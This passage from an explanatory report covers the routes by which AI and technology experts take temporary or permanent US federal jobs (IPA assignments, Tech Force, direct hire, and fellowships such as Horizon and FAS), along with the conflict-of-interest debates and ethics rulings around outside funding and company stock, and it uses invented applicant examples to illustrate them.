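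Grassley took up the reports in January 2023 as part of a review of how agencies used IPA assignments. He gave OSTP two weeks to name its assignees, describe their jobs, hand over their agreements and its own communications with FAS and Schmidt Futures, and explain how it checked for conflicts of interest. Cui and colleagues agreed that the arrangements deserved attention and the public knew too little about them. But they thought critics were grouping together very different jobs, and that a blanket crackdown would deprive agencies of expertise they could not easily get elsewhere.

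In October 2023 Politico reported on Horizon and its funding from Open Philanthropy. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, criticised the arrangement. Some AI experts also complained that Open Philanthropy's network worried too much about long-term risks from AI and too little about present harms. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

Zwetsloot answered the charge of bias in the interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy the following month. He said that Horizon took no policy positions, let fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and turned down money from donors who seemed to want particular policy outcomes. He added that people who had worked at large AI companies did not necessarily support them, and that some were quite critical.

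This is a decent answer to the suggestion that donors give fellows orders, but it is less convincing about selection. A funder who never speaks to a fellow can still influence policy by paying for some kinds of expert and not others, and Horizon's policy on donations can't prevent that. The hosts are a partial check, since they choose whom to take and supervise the work, but an agency short of money may not be very selective about an expert it doesn't have to pay.

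Some of Horizon's fellows worked in Congress, where the IPA hardly applies. Cui and colleagues note that the Act covers certain legislative agencies. The statute lists bodies such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but not members' offices or congressional committees. Reports that described these fellows as IPA assignees were therefore probably wrong. Sections 208 and 209 apply to the executive branch, so fellows in congressional offices are subject to House and Senate rules instead.

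Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opened another inquiry in 2024. He asked the Federal Trade Commission, the Commerce and Transportation departments and the National Science Foundation for documents and answers by 15 July. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, he argued that agencies had completed over 100 actions under Biden's AI order after hiring only 150 people for AI roles. He suspected that they had filled the gap with IPA assignees paid by "Big Tech". He cited a March 2024 report that Moskovitz was paying for fellows in AI roles at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce departments.

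Cruz had a point about secrecy, because agencies did not have to report their IPA assignments to OPM. The rest of his argument is weaker. Agencies already had staff who could carry out the order, so the small number of new hires is little evidence of how much outside help they used. The examples also do not involve companies paying officials. Schmidt and Moskovitz made their fortunes at Google and Facebook, but the money came from their own philanthropic ventures. It is fair to ask what they wanted from it, but their aims may have differed from the companies' aims.

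Neither inquiry changed the basic rule: an agency can still accept an assignee whose whole salary comes from outside the government.

### Why the job matters

Cui and colleagues argue that the risk depends mainly on whether the assignee leads an agency or one of its divisions, fills an ordinary staff position, or carries out a specific project.

Giving an assignee a leadership role raises constitutional questions as well as ethical ones. The Appointments Clause requires anyone who holds a continuing office and exercises significant authority to be appointed in one of a few prescribed ways. This requirement may have applied to an assignee who ran the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division early in the Biden administration. A lower official can sign most IPA agreements, but the head of the department must appoint even a junior "officer" in the constitutional sense.

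In ordinary staff positions, the main danger is a financial conflict, especially when assignees help award grants that their own universities can apply for. The ethics rules do allow a professor on full-time leave from a university to help write general rules that affect it. This exemption does not cover a professor who advises the agency one day a week, because they are not on leave.

Project work usually raises the least worrying conflicts of interest. A data scientist who comes to evaluate a programme may have no power over money or policy, and much basic research does not focus on any particular company's interests. A conflict can still arise if the researcher stands to profit from a patent or licence.

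The authors therefore want most of the safeguards to fall on senior assignees:

- The head of the department should approve assignments to continuing positions with real authority.
- Assignees should not have the power to make binding decisions that nobody can review.
- OPM should publish yearly totals and the average share of the cost that agencies pay. For senior assignees it should also publish their names, jobs, home organisations and pay arrangements.

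They would not demand a department head's signature for every data scientist, since the delay would defeat the purpose of the IPA.

Their argument is persuasive on authority but weaker on donors, because the public can't tell who funds a home organisation from its name. Even if OPM published that Aidinoff had come from FAS, readers would still need the email to learn about Schmidt Futures. An agency could fix this by asking the home organisation to name any donor whose gift was meant for a particular assignee.

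### Tech Force and company stock

Tech Force has a different problem because some participants come on unpaid leave from private companies. Technology companies commonly pay employees partly in restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that "vest", meaning that employees receive them in instalments if they stay. A participant whose shares kept vesting would receive something valuable from a company while working for the government. OPM asked the Justice Department whether this broke the ban on outside pay.

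In *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt of Standardized Restricted* (3 March 2026), the Justice Department concluded that employees who keep receiving company stock while on leave to work for the government generally do not violate § 209, which bars outside pay for government work. Its lawyers considered a hypothetical company that had awarded stock in December 2024, before anyone discussed Tech Force. The shares vested every quarter for three years, provided only that the employee stayed with the company. An employee on leave for reasons other than government service would also have received them.

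Section 209 covers only pay *for* government service, so the lawyers looked for an intentional, direct link between the stock and the federal job. They used six factors from earlier opinions:

1. whether the company has substantial dealings with the agency;
2. whether the employee can influence the government on the company's behalf;
3. whether the company says it is paying for government service;
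4. whether the circumstances point to some other motive;
5. whether people outside government can get the same benefit;
6. whether the company distributes it on a basis unrelated to government service.

Based on the facts OPM supplied, the lawyers concluded that the stock was a reward for past work and a reason to return to the company. They relied partly on a 2022 opinion that had let a Stanford employee keep a cheap mortgage while on leave for government service.

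Under the opinion, companies should decide whom to nominate only after making any discretionary stock awards, so that an award cannot be a reward for joining. It could be illegal to grant employees new stock during their federal service, or to give them better benefits than employees on leave for other jobs. More care would also be needed if a company was unusually dependent on one agency's contracts. The opinion does not cover senior executives' pay or the looser arrangements at start-ups.

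OPM also told the lawyers to assume that participants would recuse themselves from any matter affecting their company. The lawyers' analysis relied heavily on this assumption, because recusal largely removes a participant's ability to influence the government for the company. The department did not examine whether recusal would be practical.

Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, warned of the danger of conflicts of interest and told Nextgov/FCW that the Bush administration would not have let someone advise on AI while holding AI stock. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, asked in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* whether outside experts would steer decisions towards their employers. She thought that people should leave their jobs before working for the government. Michael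 Fallings, an employment lawyer, also questioned where their loyalties would lie.

In *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, OPM's director, Scott Kupor (2026), argued that nearly everyone OPM wanted from the private sector would have unvested stock or similar pay, and that making them give it up would be "unworkable". He plans to apply the same reasoning to other exchange programmes, and the opinion does allow for employees in similar positions elsewhere. Kupor accepted in April that there was some risk. In *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*, Rogelberg (2026) reported that Kupor had promised OPM would not put a former private-sector employee in a position to make a procurement decision.

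That promise is narrower than section 208, which also covers advice and recommendations. An engineer on leave from Microsoft could affect the company's sales by helping an agency decide what kind of software it needs, before anyone chooses a supplier. Participants could avoid the problem by working on systems unrelated to their employers' products. This will be harder for people from the largest companies, whose products agencies use for many purposes.

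The people OPM described to the Justice Department also differ from those likely to benefit from its opinion. OPM said Tech Force was aimed at young, relatively inexperienced workers with standard pay packages, who would not make policy. After the opinion came out, an OPM spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that it would probably be used mainly for the 100 or more managers coming from partner companies. Managers are more likely to have individually negotiated stock awards and to influence what an agency does. The legal reasoning may still hold for many of them, but each agency would need to check the facts.

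Keeping company stock creates a more direct conflict than receiving a nonprofit salary. The participant personally gains if the share price rises, and usually expects to return to the company. A fellow from Horizon or FAS normally has no such stake, and their salary does not rise with the value of a donor's investments. But the stock conflict is easier to police, because an ethics official can see which company is involved and order the employee to recuse. With a nonprofit-paid fellow, the official may not know which donors matter, and section 208 does not cover influence a donor gained by choosing which experts to fund.

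## Which route fits an applicant, and how should they use it?

The best route is usually an IPA assignment for a university researcher, Tech Force or direct hire for an engineer at an AI company, and direct hire into a junior job for a recent graduate. Three invented applicants, all US citizens, show why. Nadia is an associate professor who tests AI systems for security flaws. Ben has spent six years building machine-learning systems at a large AI company and holds unvested stock. Elena finished a bachelor's degree in computer science in 2026 and has no employer or fellowship.

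| | IPA assignment | Direct hire | Tech Force (Schedule A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nadia, professor** | Open | Open, but she would have to leave the university or get leave from it | Open, on the same terms |
| **Ben, engineer** | Closed, because his employer is a private company | Open, but he would normally have to resign | Open; he can apply himself or ask his company to nominate him |
| **Elena, graduate** | Closed, because she has no home organisation | Open, mainly at GS-9 | Open, but most jobs are at GS-14 |

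### The researcher: setting up an IPA assignment

Nadia should start by looking for an agency manager who needs her skills, because agencies do not post IPA assignments on USAJOBS. Agencies and experts traditionally find each other through personal networks, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024), which draws on a placement programme the nonprofit ran from 2021 to 2023. She could write to officials who have funded her research or work on the same problems. A proposal for a specific project, such as designing tests for the AI coding tools an agency plans to buy, will probably work better than a general offer of help.

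Once a manager is interested, a professor should tell her head of department. The guidebook advises professors to plan teaching cover for several semesters before and after the proposed dates, presumably because start dates slip.

Next, she and the manager confirm that her employer is eligible. Universities are eligible, but if she worked for a nonprofit research institute, she would ask whether any federal agency had already certified it. Certification is permanent, and some agencies publish lists of the organisations they have approved. Agencies certify an organisation only when they have a particular candidate in mind. Nadia must also have been in her job for 90 days, and if she changes employer while the paperwork is under way, the agency has to draw up a new agreement.

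The manager then writes a job description covering duties, dates, place of work and any security clearance. The description must include a General Schedule grade even if the agency pays nothing. If Nadia is to lead a team, she should ask for her powers in writing, because the advice conflicts. OPM's guidance has allowed people on IPA assignments to supervise federal employees, but the guidebook says those on detail may not.

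The guidebook recommends settling the duties before asking the university for money. It describes agreements in which the agency reimburses nothing as "exceptionally rare", so Nadia can reasonably expect the agency to contribute. In the example below, which uses invented figures, she works at the agency full-time for a year and the agency covers 75 per cent of her cost.

| Item | Invented amount |
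|---|---|
| Nadia's salary | $180,000 |
| Her benefits | $54,000 |
| **Total cost of employing her** | **$234,000** |
| Agency reimburses 75 per cent | $175,500 |
| University bears 25 per cent | $58,500 |
| University hires someone to teach her courses | $40,000 |
| **University's total spending** | **$98,500** |

Nadia receives $180,000 however the agency and the university divide the bill. The $98,500 that her dean may see as a cost is $135,500 less than the university spends on her in a normal year, although it has to do without her research. If the agency had only $120,000, it could pay the same 75 per cent share for about eight months. A foundation might fill a gap, but Nadia should not count on one. In the Partnership's experience, foundations choose what to fund and do not respond to lobbying for individual assignments. They often pay through another nonprofit, which charges a fee.

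Nadia signs the agreement first, followed by the university and the agency's hiring office. A single copy then goes to human resources, finance and ethics in turn, though the order varies by agency. The ethics office may ask her for a confidential financial disclosure. The agency sets a start date only after everyone has approved, so the manager should warn all three offices that the form is coming, especially if they rarely handle IPA assignments. If the job needs a clearance, Nadia should ask at the start how soon the agency can begin processing it.

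The ethics review should cover Nadia's existing grants. She can remain principal investigator on a federal grant, but a co-investigator who does not work for the government must also sign the application. She also needs a waiver to recommend her own university for follow-up work.

### The engineer: Tech Force or direct hire

Ben first has to decide whether he wants to go back to his company. If he does, he should find out whether it is a Tech Force partner and would nominate him. OPM has added companies such as Cisco, Scale AI and Cognition AI to the original group of partners.

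Before accepting, Ben should describe the proposed work and his stock holdings to the agency's ethics office. The Department of Commerce's Tech Force rules require a detailed analysis of duties for applicants from partner companies. The Justice Department's opinion on company stock assumes recusal, so he should look for a project that does not involve his company's products. This may rule out much of the AI work he is best at.

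If his company is not a partner or will not nominate him, Ben can register at TechForce.gov to receive links to new job announcements. An announcement for engineers at the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name) and other agencies closed on 17 July 2026. More are likely, because OPM told FedScoop in November that it was still hiring.

If Ben is ready to leave his company for good, direct hire suits him better because it can lead straight to a permanent job. He can search USAJOBS for the occupation codes 2210 (information technology), 1550 (computer science) and 0854 (computer engineering), then check whether the announcement mentions direct-hire authority and whether the appointment is permanent. He should apply in the first day or two, because an agency that reviews direct-hire applications in the order they arrive can make an offer before reading the later ones, and some announcements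 close after a set number of applications.

Applying early helps less in Tech Force, because veterans' preference applies. But OPM may send agencies several batches of candidates while an announcement is open, and an early applicant can be in the first batch.

### The graduate: starting without a sponsor

Elena's best chance is a GS-9 computer science or information technology job filled by direct hire. Data science jobs are harder to get because direct hire for them begins at GS-11. She may benefit from OPM's goal, reported by Government Executive in August 2026, that early-career workers make up at least 33 per cent of agencies' hires from outside government.

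Tech Force may be harder for graduates to get into than it looks. When it launched, Fortune (2025) reported that it required no degree and no minimum work experience. The July announcement on USAJOBS also required no degree, but applicants had to show the skills expected at GS-14. People normally acquire these through a year of work at the grade below, though applicants could use other evidence, including internships and volunteering. Elena should apply if she has built software that people use, but coursework alone is unlikely to be enough.

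Several of the usual ways into government are closed, including the Presidential Management Fellows programme and the US Digital Corps. Go Government advertises a paid internship programme, Future Leaders in Public Service, but it is for students, and applications for spring 2027 closed on 18 September.

### Résumés, tests and proof of AI skills

OPM's Merit Hiring Plan of May 2025 limited federal résumés to two pages and added four short essay questions to most job announcements at GS-5 and above, including one on how the applicant would advance the president's policies. The July Tech Force announcement kept the two-page limit but did not list essays among its required documents. Because requirements differ, applicants should read each announcement and preview its questionnaire before they start.

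The résumé for that announcement had to give the month and year of each job and the hours worked per week. Reviewers would not read cover letters or follow links, so a public code portfolio could not make up for a vague description such as "Worked on machine learning." Ben might instead write, "Built and deployed a model that sorts 40,000 customer messages a week; wrote its tests and agreed the error limits with the support team." This invented example covers all three kinds of experience the announcement required: software engineering, putting technology to use in an organisation, and working with people outside the technical team.

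Tech Force applicants also took a general online assessment that took about two hours and a 90-minute coding test that they could not pause. They had until 48 hours after the closing date to finish the general assessment. OPM usually reuses those answers for a year when someone applies for another job with the same assessment, so it is worth being rested before starting.

### What the fellowships offer

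A placement organisation can help applicants who have no government contacts, but none of the main AI fellowships was taking applications for federal placements in early December 2026.

The Horizon Fellowship has three tracks: the executive branch, Congress and think tanks. Binghamton University lists the following terms for 2027. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' experience and no PhD, can go only to think tanks, so this year's programme could not have placed Elena in an agency. Their salary is quoted as an annual rate, so they earn about $39,000 over their six-month term. Fellows and senior fellows serve for a year and may be able to renew for a second. Everyone also receives $17,000 towards benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington.

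Horizon runs the AI Rapid Response Fellowship for people who can start work in an executive-branch office without much training. Ogar (2026) gives its terms in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*. The fellowship favours people who already have a clearance, and it would have suited Ben well if he was willing to leave his company.

| Programme | Where fellows work | Salary | Status in early December 2026 |
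|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, junior fellow | Think tanks | $78,000 | Closed 30 August |
| Horizon, fellow | Agencies, Congress or think tanks | $130,000 | Closed 30 August |
| Horizon, senior fellow | Agencies, Congress or think tanks | $190,000 or more | Closed 30 August |
| AI Rapid Response, fellow | Executive branch | $170,000 to $200,000 or more | Closed 22 July |
| AI Rapid Response, senior fellow | Executive branch | From $250,000 | Closed 22 July |
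| FAS Impact Fellowship | Federal agencies | Varies by post | No federal placements listed |

Citizenship rules differ by program. The main Horizon Fellowship accepts anyone eligible to work in the United States, according to Rutgers, though individual hosts may have stricter rules. The Rapid Response Fellowship takes only US citizens, and the July Tech Force announcement was open to citizens and US nationals.

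Horizon's 2027 fellows train from January to March, look for hosts in April and May, and mostly start in the summer. If Horizon keeps the same calendar, the next call will come in mid-2027. Applicants answer short written questions before interviews, reference checks and a paid work test. *Horizon Fellowship 2027 for Emerging Tech Experts (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) gives a limit of 100 words per answer. Elena could also watch for Horizon's Career Accelerator, an online programme that helps people find AI policy jobs and can fund short internships. The La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) lists final-year undergraduates among the intended applicants. The Accelerator's last round closed on 21 June.

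On 30 November 2026, FAS's *Impact Fellowship Opportunities* (2023) listed FAS staff jobs and a part-time fellowship on wildfire policy, but no post in a federal agency. FAS had not marked the Impact Fellowship as closed. FAS's *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* describes a part-time policy project with a $5,000 stipend, not a government placement, and applications for it closed on 7 September.

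If federal placements return, applicants should ask how FAS will employ them. According to FAS's *Impact Fellowship FAQ* (2023), most Impact Fellows are contractors whom FAS places through IPA assignments or similar arrangements. It is unclear how a new contractor would satisfy the IPA's 90-day rule, and a contractor may have no job to return to.

### A temporary posting or a permanent job?

Advice on which route to choose depends on what the adviser wants a posting to achieve. The Partnership for Public Service recommends IPA assignments as a way to contribute without leaving one's field. John Whitmer, the first FAS Impact Fellow, did roughly this. He worked at the Department of Education after more than 20 years in education technology, and now runs a company that helps organisations build and evaluate AI for education. In FAS's *I've always been around people who make a living by caring*,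 he said that the fellowship had shown him how government makes decisions and that the barriers to change often came from good intentions.

Horizon presents its fellowship as the start of a longer career and says over 90 per cent of its alumni went on to full-time roles in policy and government. That is encouraging, but the figure includes jobs outside government, and its applicants generally want a policy career already.

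Some in Congress want to let temporary technologists stay. In November, Newhouse (2026) reported in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* on a House bill whose sponsor wants to "open the door" to longer service. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the bill will probably have to be reintroduced, and applicants can't count on a Tech Force post becoming permanent.

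A temporary posting carries little risk for Nadia, who has a secure job. Elena has more to gain from a permanent job, even though she would have little protection during her first year. Ben's choice depends mostly on whether his company will promise to take him back.

### What to settle before accepting

- Who pays, and for how long? An applicant should find out whether the money is already approved for the whole term and who takes over if a funder withdraws.
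- Which benefits come with the post? Someone on an IPA detail cannot join the federal health or retirement plans and has to keep the home organisation's cover. At Commerce, Tech Force fellows appointed for more than a year can join the federal plans. FAS has given its contractors an extra $2,000 a month instead of benefits.
- Is there a job to go back to? Someone returning from an IPA assignment should get their old position or one with comparable pay, duties and seniority. Ben should get his company's promise in writing, including what happens to his stock.
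- How long will the clearance take? The wait can last months, so applicants should not resign or move until they have a final offer and a start date.
- What happens to outside income? An agency can sometimes treat consulting fees that a professor has to give up as part of her academic pay. This could bring Nadia under an extra restriction on later work, which applies to pay above a threshold close to $200,000. If the agency added $30,000 for lost consulting to her $180,000 salary, she would cross it.
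- Which matters will require recusal? The ethics office should list the companies and projects in writing. If the list covers most of the job, the applicant should ask for different work.
- What limits apply to later jobs? Former officials may never represent someone else before the government on a specific contract, grant or similar matter in which they were substantially involved. For matters that were only under their official responsibility in their last year, the ban lasts two years. People paid above the senior threshold also may not represent anyone before their former agency for a year. These rules generally cover IPA detailees too.
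- What if the administration or the budget changes? Commerce can end a Tech Force appointment early for "administrative reasons". After Trump ended the Presidential Management Fellows programme in 2025, agencies dismissed hundreds of fellows or put them on leave, including one who was about to buy her first home, as Fortune (2025) reported. Applicants should ask how much notice they would get, and those with no job to return to should keep some savings.
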